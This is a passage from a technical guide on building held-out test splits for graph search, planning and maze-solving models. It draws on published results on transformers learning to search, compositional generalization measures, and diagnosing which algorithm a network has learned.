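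### Matching two families

To match two families, the designer can generate a large pool of instances from each and sort them into bins by node count, path length and lookahead. The designer then builds the two test sets by drawing the same number of instances from each family within a bin, skipping bins that only one family can fill. If the model scores lower on the new family, differences in those three properties are not the reason.

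Some statistics can't vary independently. If a component is a connected piece of a graph, then

loops = edges − nodes + components,

where "loops" means independent loops. A 20-node tree has 19 edges and no loops, and a connected 20-node graph with 22 edges has three. Adding loops to a connected graph of fixed size therefore always adds edges. The control is to add the same number of edges where they don't create another route from start to goal. Both test sets then have equally many edges and loops, but the model has to compare routes in only one of them.

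These are the most useful statistics to vary on purpose, preferably one at a time:

| Statistic | How to vary it | Hold steady | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Concentrate the edges on a few nodes | Nodes, edges | Moving towards nodes with many edges |
| Loops | Add a second, longer route to the goal | Path length, edges | Taking any route that arrives |
| Branching | Put choices along the route, not only at the start | Path length, nodes | Searching only before the first move |
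| Components | Divide the graph into two pieces | Nodes, average degree | Assuming that all nodes are connected |
| Dead ends | Lengthen the wrong branches | Path length, nodes | Ruling out only branches that end at once |

Different generators can produce the same graph, especially at small sizes, so the designer still has to compare canonical forms across the training and held-out families.

### Three generators for one search task

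In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained the same network separately on three families of graphs and tested each version on all three. The graphs have one-way edges, no cycles and at most 41 nodes. The model receives the edge list, start and goal, and has to predict the next node. Any next node on a path to the goal counts as correct.

The random ("naïve") generator puts the nodes in order and gives each node one parent with probability 5/8, or two, three or four parents with probability 1/8 each. It chooses the parents at random from the earlier nodes. It then shuffles the node names and picks a start and goal at random, trying again if no path joins them.

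Large lookaheads are exponentially rare in this family because a lookahead of *L* requires two paths of at least *L* edges that leave the start and never meet. If every node had one parent, the 41st node would be only 4.3 edges from the first on average. Extra parents create shortcuts and make separate paths merge, so such a pair becomes much less likely with each additional edge. Saparov and colleagues sampled ten million 41-node graphs and describe lookaheads above 6 as possible but astronomically unlikely.

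The star generator makes path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms.

The balanced generator first chooses the lookahead, with every value from 1 to 20 equally likely. It makes a chain of that length from start to goal, then adds wrong branches that are at least as long. These branches alone would leave clues, because the start would be the only node with no incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, and extra nodes with up to three parents and three children. The extra nodes attach mostly to nodes that already have many edges, which creates a few hubs. But by the paper's formula, a balanced graph has at most six more nodes than its branches need, so it is still mostly a star.

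The exact-match filter on the training data misses renamed copies. This matters most for stars, since only 118 stars with two or more arms fit within 41 nodes, counting renamed copies as the same star. Almost every test star must have had a renamed copy in the star model's training data, so that model's scores on the other two families are more informative.

### Accuracy on each family

Besides these three models, a fourth trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of 12 or less. All four had six layers. The last six columns show accuracy on balanced graphs by lookahead:

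| Trained on | Random | Star | 1–4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99% | 81% | 93–100% | 26% | 33% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The model trained on random graphs did well on balanced graphs up to a lookahead of 4, so unfamiliar structure alone did little to lower its accuracy. From 5 upwards it was apparently guessing. If the number of branches is equally likely to be anything from two to the most that fit into 41 nodes, picking a branch at random would score about 25% at a lookahead of 5, 36% at 10 and 50% from 14 upwards, close to the model's scores. Its accuracy rises with lookahead only because fewer branches fit when each one is longer.

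The star model had the opposite weakness. It could search 20 steps along separate arms but solved only 65% of random graphs, most of which have a lookahead of 1 or 2. This is probably because paths in random graphs often merge, while the arms of a star never do. Its high scores on balanced graphs are less surprising because those graphs closely resemble stars.

Only the model trained on the full balanced family did well on every test, and Saparov and colleagues conclude that it can search almost any graph that fits in its input. The evidence for that is good but incomplete. No test combined a long search with the many merging paths of a random graph, because large lookaheads occur only in stars and balanced graphs.

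The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 99% at 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16. From 17 on, it did no better than guessing between two branches. A lack of layers can't explain the drop, because the model trained on the full range also had six layers and scored 97% at 20.

### The search algorithm recovered from the weights

To find out how the models solve the task, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then replaced node names in the input to learn which names each important attention step depended on. Finally, they linked these steps into a map of the computation for each of 2,000 inputs.

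The maps suggest that the model searches from every node at once. Each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. If node 3 is in node 1's set and node 5 is in node 3's set, the next layer can copy node 5 into node 1's set. Each layer can double the size of the sets by merging them like this. Saparov and colleagues call this path-merging. They found it in 92–99% of the inputs they examined for the balanced model, but in at most 5% for an untrained network.

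The method gives stronger evidence that these merges occur than that they produce the answer. In the model trained on random graphs, the method found path-merging in 88% of balanced graphs with a lookahead of 5, where the model's accuracy was 26%. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, it found path-merging in 84% of graphs with a lookahead of 19, where accuracy was 50%. Evidently, a model can gather information about every node on the path and still choose the wrong branch.

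The maps also suggest why generalization stopped soon after a lookahead of 14. The models often merged smaller sets than they could have, since training required searches of at most 12 steps and six layers could handle those without the largest merges.

### Larger graphs and the forecast about scale

Training became much harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on 236 million balanced examples, with 14 random initialisations for each maximum graph size up to 50 nodes. The share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero at the largest sizes. With graphs of up to 31 nodes, they also varied the model's size from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters and found no clear relation between size and the amount of training needed. The results were similar when they wrote the edges as English sentences. When they let the model write out a depth-first search,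 three layers were enough, but larger graphs were still harder to learn.

From these results, they predicted in 2024 that standard training would not teach future transformers to search, though they acknowledged that much larger models or other training methods might succeed. Their models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones of the time.

Less than a year later, Rameshkumar, Huang, Saparov and colleagues tested large models on a modified version of the balanced generator in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason in writing before answering, did well at small lookaheads. Their accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller ones when there were more branches. Even with two branches, a lookahead of 100 needs more than 200 nodes, so these models searched much larger graphs than the small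 transformers could learn to search. They had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which fits the suggestion that a different training method might help. Both models are now well out of date, so their collapse is weak evidence about the limits of current models.

The collapse is also weak evidence that the models rely on a search shortcut. They failed even on long chains, which offer no choice of path, but were almost perfect when the prompt listed the chain's edges in order. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, its written attempt had overlooked an edge in the list.

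### The path-star task

The path-star task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* was difficult even for models trained on the same family of star-shaped graphs. The model has to write the whole arm from the centre to the goal, but models trained in the usual way choose an arm at random.

The usual training method gives the model the correct earlier nodes at every step. If the arm is S, P, Q, R, the model can predict Q from P, and R from Q, by looking up a single edge. Only predicting P requires knowing where the goal is. Once the model has learned the lookup, it can learn to search only from the P token in each example. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the failure to this training objective, since transformers can learn the task under a modified objective but not from more data alone.

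Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes to the training data make the task learnable. He trained small models on 100 million examples each, usually with five runs per setting, and counted a run as successful if it got more than 95% of test paths right. This selection comes from the full results in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, with arm length counted in nodes, including the start:

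| Change to training | 2 arms of 5 | 5 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 7 | 5 arms of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| List each arm's edges in order | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Include shorter arms | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Use other nodes on the arm as goals | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Train mostly on trees with up to four branches per fork | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Train mostly on "split trees" | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
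| Also rank the nodes still to come | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% |

In a split tree, an arm can fork into a plain chain and a branch that contains the goal. The model must write the plain chain first and then jump to the other branch. No edge in the list joins the nodes on either side of the jump, so the lookup fails there and the model gets extra practice at finding the branch with the goal.

Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem to learn from. This fits the results well, although he leaves open why a model needs these easier versions. Training on stars with different numbers of arms but only one arm length never succeeded, so variety alone is not enough. All the methods failed on large enough stars.

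The split-tree experiment does not cleanly test a held-out family, because 10% of the training examples were path-stars. But the models learned nothing from a hundred million path-stars without the trees, so it was adding the trees that allowed them to learn.

These findings also help explain why Saparov and colleagues' star model scored 100%. It trained on arms of many lengths and had to predict only the next node, so most of its training did not go into learning the lookup. Its tokens could also attend to the whole prompt, whereas tokens in Frydenlund's models could attend only to earlier ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

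Changing the training objective can work even better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to also predict its own next internal state scored close to 100% on every path-star shape tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that models trained to predict several tokens at once worked backwards from the goal.

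### Building a family against a suspected heuristic

A designer who suspects that a model relies on a particular heuristic can build a family of graphs where that heuristic fails. The designer first writes the heuristic as a program and runs it on the training family. If the heuristic scores much lower than the model, it can't explain the model's success. Otherwise, the designer looks for graphs where the heuristic and the correct answer disagree, and for similar graphs where they agree.

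Take the rule from the introduction that moves to the neighbour with the most edges. This 11-node graph tests it with two queries:

- On one side of the start S is a plain chain, S–A–B–C–D.
- On the other side, S links to E. Nodes E, F, G and H all link to one another, and a short chain F–I–J leads out of the cluster.

D and J are both four edges from S, and both queries have a lookahead of 4. E has four edges and A has two, so the rule always moves to E first. That move is right for J and wrong for D. A model that searches correctly gets both first moves right, while one that guesses gets each right half the time. Because both queries use the same graph, differences in size or density can't explain the result.

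Ye and colleagues used two separate clusters to test whether a model answers yes-or-no connectivity questions by the rule that nodes with many edges are connected. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023) had earlier tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 120 graphs of each of two types. In the first type, the queried nodes are the two ends of a chain, which are connected but have one edge each. In the second, they are in two separate dense components.

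The paper reports a drop of more than 40 percentage points and concludes that the model relied on spurious correlations. But that drop occurred only on chains, with one style of prompt. The correct answer was also always "yes" for the chains and always "no" for the dense components, which makes it possible to work out how often the model answered "yes", assuming that every wrong answer was the opposite one:

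| Prompt | Accuracy on ordinary graphs | "Yes" for chain ends | "Yes" across dense components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Solved examples | 83% | 45% | 27% |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 85% | 41% | 15% |
| The same, majority of five answers | 83% | 44% | 17% |
| Request to reason, no examples | 66% | 93% | 48% |

A model using a degree rule would answer "yes" more often for the dense components. This model answered "yes" less often for them with every prompt, so a degree rule can't be the main explanation. A general tendency to answer "no", or difficulty following long chains, fits the results better.

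The remedy is to test both the chains and the dense graphs with pairs of nodes from the same component and pairs from different components. A model that always answers "no" would score 50% on both families, while a model using a degree rule would answer "yes" to all the dense pairs and "no" to most of the chain pairs. The chain queries should also include nearby nodes, so that a failure to cover long distances is not mistaken for a degree rule.

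### Whether an unfamiliar family is a fair test

The usual argument for testing a model on families of graphs it never saw is that a correct search procedure would not depend on the family. Breadth-first search, for example, follows the same rules on a star as on a random graph. Blaming a model for failing on unseen structures may nonetheless seem unfair, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* avoids this objection by drawing training and test graphs from the same distribution.

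That reply works only if the training family requires every part of the procedure. In a tree, a search never reaches the same node by two routes, so training doesn't require a model to handle that case. If the model then fails on graphs with loops, it may still have learned a correct algorithm for trees. For example, *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that an agent trained on trees of depth 1, where it never has to back out of a branch below the root, does not reliably learn to do so. Further training on trees of depth 2 teaches it this step, and the paper proves that the agent can then search deeper trees.

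A narrow family can be enough if it requires every step. Ma and Sojoudi trained a two-layer transformer on written depth-first searches of a single graph, a short chain leading to a node with several children, with the nodes renamed each time. They prove that the error on every other directed graph with the same number of nodes shrinks towards zero as training continues. In a simulation with 16 nodes, the model eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test states from 300 random graphs that included cycles. The last states it learned were ones where a node had an edge back to the node the search had come from, a structure absent from the training graph.

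This result depends on a heavily constrained setup. The first layer and parts of the second were fixed in advance, and the symmetric starting weights left only eight numbers to learn in the idealised training. An ordinary transformer has far more ways to fit one graph shape, so its failure on a new family is less surprising.

The objection is weaker when the training family contains the structure but the model rarely sees it. Saparov and colleagues' random generator can produce any acyclic graph with at most four incoming edges per node, including stars and graphs with large lookaheads. The model trained on its graphs failed at a lookahead of 5 because such instances were rare, though a correct procedure would have solved them.

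As with depth, a reference model trained on both families can show whether the network is able to learn the new family at all. The balanced model was much the same kind of reference for the star model. With the same six layers, it scored 99% on random graphs, so the star model's 65% was due to its training data, not a limit of the network.

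## Holding out new combinations of known parts

In a compositional split, every part of a test instance occurs in training, but the combination does not. For example, a model might train on graphs with a loop and on graphs with a long dead end, then be tested on graphs with both. If the model fails, the reason is not that it never trained on one of these structures, which is a possible explanation when the test uses a new graph family.

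### Choosing the parts

The designer has to decide what counts as a part:

| Part | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Routes that use A–B or B–D, but never both | A route that uses A–B and then B–D |
| Subgraph | Triangles joined to triangles, squares joined to squares | A triangle joined to a square |
| Action type | Problems with locked doors, and problems with balls to carry | Carrying a ball through a locked door |
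| Subgoal | Put block 1 on block 2, or put block 2 on block 3 | Both at once |

The choice of parts largely decides the result. Nearly every unseen Blocksworld plan is a new sequence of the same four actions, so if actions are the parts, even a random split counts as compositional. If the parts are subgoals, the model also has to put them in the right order. For example, if it puts block 1 on block 2 first, it has to take block 1 off again before it can put block 2 on block 3. A model could fail this test even if it can join two plans whose order doesn't matter.

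The best parts to recombine work the same way wherever they occur. Subgraphs often fail this requirement because a new connection between two of a subgraph's nodes can create a shortcut that changes the best route through it. Joining subgraphs by single edges, without forming a loop, prevents this.

A new combination can also have the same effect as one seen in training. In Gripper, picking up ball 1 and then ball 2 leads to the same state as picking them up in the opposite order. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measured how much such equivalents help. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of string operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and to write only the final string. They then grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs. Accuracy on new sequences was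 70% when every test sequence had a training sequence in its group, but 4% when each group was entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

The threshold for grouping sequences matters a great deal. Grouping only those that agreed on at least 95% of inputs gave 84% accuracy on the supposedly clean split, because weaker equivalents still appeared in both the training and test sets. A designer of a planning test can similarly group action sequences by the state they reach and put each group entirely in one set.

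A model's score on new combinations depends on how much of its working it writes down. On another set of operations, with no equivalent sequences, models that wrote only the final string scored zero on new combinations, while models that wrote the string after each operation were almost perfect on sequences of the training length.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, introduced a measure of how compositional a split is, along with CFQ, a set of English questions that a network has to translate into database queries. The parts should be distributed as similarly as possible in training and testing, and the combinations as differently as possible. Both comparisons use the same formula:

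divergence = 1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*<sup>α</sup> *q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1−α</sup>,

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of part or combination *k* in training and *q<sub>k</sub>* is its share in testing. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for parts and 0.1 for combinations. They also give less weight to a combination that usually occurs inside a particular larger one, which avoids counting it twice.

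Suppose every graph consists of two motifs (small subgraphs), each either a triangle (T) or a square (S). The test set contains equal numbers of TS and ST graphs. In each of these training sets, half the motifs are triangles, so the divergence of the parts is 0:

| Training graphs | Divergence of combinations, α = 0.1 | The same with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% TT, 50% SS | 1 | 1 |
| 49.5% TT, 49.5% SS, 0.5% TS, 0.5% ST | 0.37 | 0.90 |
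| 45% TT, 45% SS, 5% TS, 5% ST | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 25% of each | 0.07 | 0.29 |

For the third row, the calculation is 1 − 2 × 0.05<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.9</sup> = 0.21. Because α is low, the measure depends mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, so even 1% of leaked graphs lowers it sharply.

The first row has the highest divergence but would make a poor experiment. Its training graphs always repeat the same motif, so a model could learn that the second motif matches the first. With more motifs, the designer can hold out some pairs without creating such a pattern.

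Keysers and colleagues allow a divergence of up to 0.02 between the parts in the training and test sets. A split can meet this limit even if some test parts never occur in training. For example, if a motif missing from training makes up 3% of the motifs in the test set, the divergence can be as low as 0.015. Their method therefore also requires every test part to occur in training, which the designer has to check separately.

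Their program builds a split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding one example at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to escape a poor arrangement. Three kinds of network scored 97–99% on a random split of CFQ but only 15–19% on splits with the highest divergence the program could reach, about 0.7. The test examples in those splits were also longer on average, but across many splits, divergence predicted accuracy much better than length did.

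A high divergence does not always make a test harder. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) used the task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They kept the test set fixed and added invented words and sentence structures to the training set. These additions occurred only in training, so they increased the divergence of both parts and combinations. Yet accuracy rose from 0–3% to roughly 60–90%, probably because the model had more examples of how a new word or structure behaves. Divergence is therefore useful for comparing splits of one pool of instances, but a poor guide to difficulty when the training sets contain different parts.

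### Paths through unseen chains of motifs

*Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* describes an early planning experiment with held-out combinations. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a single 200-node directed graph without cycles, which the models had to store in their weights. They put every edge into the training set as a one-step path, so no test path contained an unfamiliar edge. They also added all the paths between 20% of the connected node pairs, then tested the models on other pairs.

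A one-layer model scored 99.6% on 500 held-out node pairs. This is weak evidence that it joined parts of known routes, since a training route between other nodes could pass through both nodes of a test pair. Khona and colleagues found a simple rule that closely matches the model's behavior: add a vector for the current node to one for the goal, then move to the node whose vector best matches the sum. The rule scored 99.8%, and more than 75% of its paths were identical to the model's. The vectors seem to encode an approximate distance to the goal, so the model may not combine stored routes.

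A path-length threshold makes the test stricter because no training path can contain a whole test path for the model to copy. In a graph with ten layers of 20 nodes, the models trained on pairs of nodes fewer than a chosen number of layers apart and had to say whether a path joined pairs at least that far apart. Models that wrote out a path before answering did better than models that answered immediately, and their advantage was larger when the training paths were shorter. However, the test paths were also longer than the training paths, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of joining pieces from the difficulty of length.

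Another experiment used whole graphs as parts. Khona and colleagues made ten random graphs of 100 nodes each, which they call motifs, and linked several of them into a chain. Each prompt gave example paths across every link in the chain, then asked for a path from the first motif to the last. They used 35 of the 45 possible motif pairs for training and kept 10 for testing. Each motif belongs to nine pairs, of which seven on average were used in training.

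The models could follow chains that contained unseen pairs, but only when the chains had no more than six motifs, the maximum in training. A path counted as correct only if it reached the goal and used every link. This is good evidence that the models could cross familiar motifs in a new order. It doesn't show that they could work out the order themselves, because the examples in the prompt gave it to them.

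### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) held out entire PDDL domains in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 40,000 examples from ten domains, with a fifth of the examples reserved for validation. Each example contained the domain's rules, a problem and a plan. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains, but for none of 500 problems from two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase.

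They then tried three changes:

- **Anonymized symbols.** Codes such as a_0 and p_3 replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The codes changed from one problem to the next, and the training data introduced them gradually.
- **Compact plans.** The plans no longer had step numbers, brackets or an end marker.
- **Verifier rewards.** After one pass through the compact plans, the model trained by reinforcement learning on plans it wrote itself. A plan checker gave 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan that ran but missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan with an impossible action.

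The table shows the percentage of valid plans for the domains that changed most, along with the averages:

| Domain | Original | Anonymized | Compact | Verifier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
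| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model is highly sensitive to names and formatting, but the averages exaggerate this sensitivity. With the Maintenance domain excluded, anonymized symbols lower the average only from 81.2% to 79.3%. The drop for compact plans comes entirely from Blocksworld and Floor-tile, and the average for the other eight domains rises from 79.9% to 80.6%. Each version was also trained only once. The original model's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the data, so part of the collapse to 4% could reflect unstable training.

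Verifier rewards raised the share of valid plans in the ten domains from 51.9% after the first pass to 78.1%, but made no difference on the two unseen domains.

### Whether an unseen domain tests recombination

A new domain usually brings new names and new rules as well as new combinations. In the usual version of Briefcase, for example, moving the briefcase also changes the location of everything inside it. In Transport, one of the training domains, driving a truck changes only the truck's location, and a package gets a new location when the truck unloads it. A model that had learned only the Transport rule would lack a part it needs for Briefcase.

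New names probably don't explain why the model solved nothing in the new domains, since the anonymized version, which had trained with names that changed in every problem, also solved nothing. The model could read the new rules, which were in the prompt, and could apparently tell which actions were possible, but not which were useful. Its plans mostly had correct syntax and rarely broke an action's preconditions, but they went in loops or wandered without reaching the goal.

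The new problems may also have been hard for this model, which solved only 16% of Satellite problems even after training on that domain. Belcamino and colleagues did not check this by training a reference model on Rover and Briefcase.

The result is weak evidence about much larger models. In the random-name test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems from Rovers, one of the four domains it did not recognise. It may have been trained on similar problems, though, so the test doesn't show that it can solve problems from an unseen domain.

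A designer can test recombination more directly by building domains from a fixed set of rules. Four rules might cover carrying objects, unlocking doors, refuelling a vehicle and painting tiles. These form six pairs, so the model can train on problems that need five of the pairs and be tested on problems that need the sixth. Every action keeps the same name, preconditions and effects in training and testing, and each rule in the test pair appears in training with the other two rules. The reference model trains on all six pairs.

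### Checking that the model had a fair chance

A failure on new combinations is informative only if the model had learned the parts. The easiest problem to find is a part that never occurs in training. For example, *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports a 92% success rate on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 1 to 15 disks, and traces most of the failures to arithmetic with numbers and tokens that the model had not seen. Handling the arithmetic separately eliminated these failures, so they were not evidence that the model couldn't recombine steps.

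A model can still fail on new combinations after seeing every part in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, with 64 possible tasks in all. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied how many tasks these covered. Four tasks are enough to include every object, container and button, but training on four gave only 0.8% success on new combinations. Training on 16 tasks, chosen to include every pair of choices exactly once, raised this to 78.2%, almost the same as the 78.6% overall success rate after training on all 64.

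The designer should therefore count how many different partners each part has in training, as well as how often the part occurs. But the number of partners is not always the main limit. In Tong and colleagues' maps, covering more nodes helped more than pairing each start with more goals.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) measures more exactly how much training evidence supports each new combination. In its main task, a random lookup table maps two input tokens to a hidden intermediate value, and a second table maps that value and a third token to the answer. Two pairs of tokens with the same intermediate value are interchangeable, but the model can discover this only by seeing both pairs with the same third token. One such shared context was often not enough. Test instances supported by more shared contexts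 reached high accuracy sooner, while those with none stayed at chance. In planning, two opening action sequences that reach the same state are also interchangeable, so the designer can count how many goals they share in training.

The position of a part matters too. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as operations moved to positions where they had been rare in training, even when models wrote every intermediate result. If a motif always comes first in the training chains, a test that puts it last in a new combination changes its position as well as the motif it is paired with.

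The constant-error baseline for long paths also applies to chains of parts. A model that crosses each motif correctly 95% of the time should complete a chain of six about 74% of the time. A score of 70% would therefore be weak evidence that the model has trouble combining motifs, while 20% would be strong evidence. Models often have trouble combining parts even when they handle each part reliably. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single skills often improved those skills but did not reliably help with tasks that combined them.

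After the main test, the designer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few examples of the held-out combinations. When Wang and colleagues did this with one demonstration per task, the robot's success rate on those combinations rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. One demonstration per task could hardly have taught the robot to grasp objects and press buttons from scratch, so it had probably already learned the movements but could not select the right ones for a new instruction.

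## Using several splits to test for a specific algorithm

Very different methods can produce the same score on a single split. To find out which method a network uses, a designer can list the possible methods, work out what each would score on every split, and test the network on the splits where those scores differ.

### Six candidates and what they predict

Suppose a network has trained on small loop-free mazes written in coordinates. It could be using any of these methods:

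- **Lookup** stores the training mazes with their answers and recognises rotated or reflected copies.
- **Nearest neighbour** copies the route from the most similar training maze.
- **The degree rule** moves to the unvisited neighbour with the most open passages.
- **Greedy movement** goes to the unvisited neighbour closest to the goal on the grid, whatever walls lie beyond it.
- **Dead-end filling** closes every cell that has only one open passage, except the start and goal, and repeats this until no such cell is left.
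- **Breadth-first search** spreads out from the start one step at a time, records how it first reached each cell, and follows these records back from the goal.

Breadth-first search always finds a shortest path. Dead-end filling also finds it in any loop-free maze, because removing the dead ends leaves only the path from start to goal. In the six-node example from the introduction, dead-end filling removes C and then stops, because B, D and E form a loop. That leaves both the shortest path, A-B-D-F, and a longer one, A-B-E-D-F.

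The table shows what share of test mazes each method should solve. "Same" means the same share as on the random split. This assumes that the larger mazes and new combinations have route lengths and numbers of forks similar to those in the random split.

| Method | Random split | New mazes | Larger mazes | Longer routes | Mazes with loops | New combinations, no loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
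| Lookup | Repeats only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | Near-copies | Near-copies | Few | 0% | Few | Few |
| Degree rule | Some | Same | Same | Fewer | Varies | Same |
| Greedy movement | Some | Same | Same | Fewer | Often more | Same |
| Dead-end filling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Fails if two routes stay open | 100% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

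The last two methods differ only in the column for loops, so a network could pass every other split and still be unable to compare two routes.

The two methods also need different numbers of rounds. Dead-end filling can close all the current dead ends at once, so it takes as many rounds as the deepest side passage has cells, however long the route is. Breadth-first search takes one round per step of the route, or fewer rounds if each layer multiplies the distance reached, as in Ye and colleagues' connectivity models. At one step per round, a 20-step corridor with one-cell side passages needs one round of filling but 20 of search, while a two-step route beside a 20-cell dead end needs 20 rounds of filling but two of search. A network with a limited number of layers should therefore fail on different mazes depending on which method it uses.

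Comparing the network's answers with a rule's maze by maze is more informative than comparing their total scores, but the two can agree on most mazes even if the network doesn't use the rule. If the rule solves 90% of the mazes, the network solves 99%, and each maze has one right answer, they must agree on at least 89% of mazes. The best evidence that the network uses the rule comes from mazes where both give the same wrong answer.

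### A network that almost fills dead ends

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024) makes this kind of comparison for two published networks. DT-Net applies the same block of layers repeatedly to a picture of a maze, then outputs a picture of the route. PI-Net is similar but is designed to run until its internal state stops changing. Both were trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels, each showing 5 × 5 cells and the walls between them. The training mazes had no loops, and every start was at a dead end.

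Knutson and colleagues changed one property at a time and counted an answer as correct only if it was a valid path of minimal length:

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net | Dead-end filling predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 99 × 99 | 100% | Near 100% at smaller sizes, lower above 59 × 59 | 100% |
| 9 × 9, start anywhere | 72% | 94% | 100% |
| With loops | Sharp fall | Sharp fall | Sharp fall |

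DT-Net's result on large mazes is impressive, although it needed up to 3,000 iterations. The test used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% at any one size.

The 72% is an average over starts with different numbers of exits. Some had only one exit, as in training, so accuracy on starts with several exits must have been below 72%. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of exits rose, and extra iterations did not help.

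On mazes with loops, DT-Net's output often included the loops, which dead-end filling would also leave open. Knutson and colleagues therefore ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, all with the start at a dead end. DT-Net's output matched the algorithm's on 98.8% of them. The match was close at all sizes and numbers of loops, so it did not come only from easy mazes that both solved. PI-Net's output matched much less often, but the mismatch was usually just a few missing pixels of the route.

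The agreement on wrong answers is strong evidence that DT-Net uses dead-end filling, but the result for start positions with several exits contradicts the claim that it runs the algorithm exactly. In a loop-free maze, the extra exits lead only to dead ends, which the algorithm would close. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned the algorithm approximately.

The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, and many errors were in the start cell or right next to it. Every maze has one start regardless of size, so this fits a fault in how the network handles the start better than a general fault in closing dead ends. But some answers were missing large parts of the route, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern.

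No random split or size split could have revealed this fault, because the number of exits at the start never varied. Before choosing test mazes, a designer should therefore list every property that is constant in the training set, since the network might depend on any of them.

A much simpler model shows the pattern that dead-end filling should produce. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with only 18 weights on 30 × 30 loop-free mazes. It starts with every open cell marked as part of the route, and its weights make it unmark one dead-end cell at each move. It solved all 1,000 loop-free test mazes but none of 1,000 mazes with loops, so its weights and its test scores are both evidence that it uses dead-end filling. When Hoover and colleagues added a hidden layer whose values fall with distance from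 the goal, and trained the model on mazes with loops, it solved 999 of the 1,000 mazes with loops.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

The obvious remedy for DT-Net is to add loops to the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net, and of a simpler relative of PI-Net, on 9 × 9 mazes in which each wall between neighbouring cells was opened with a fixed probability. Raising this probability from zero to 0.01 greatly increased accuracy across the test mazes, most of which had loops.

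That is less surprising than it sounds, because about 15% of the training mazes have at least one loop. A 5 × 5 grid has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells, and a loop-free maze joins 24 of them. Each of the remaining 16 walls opens with a probability of 0.01.

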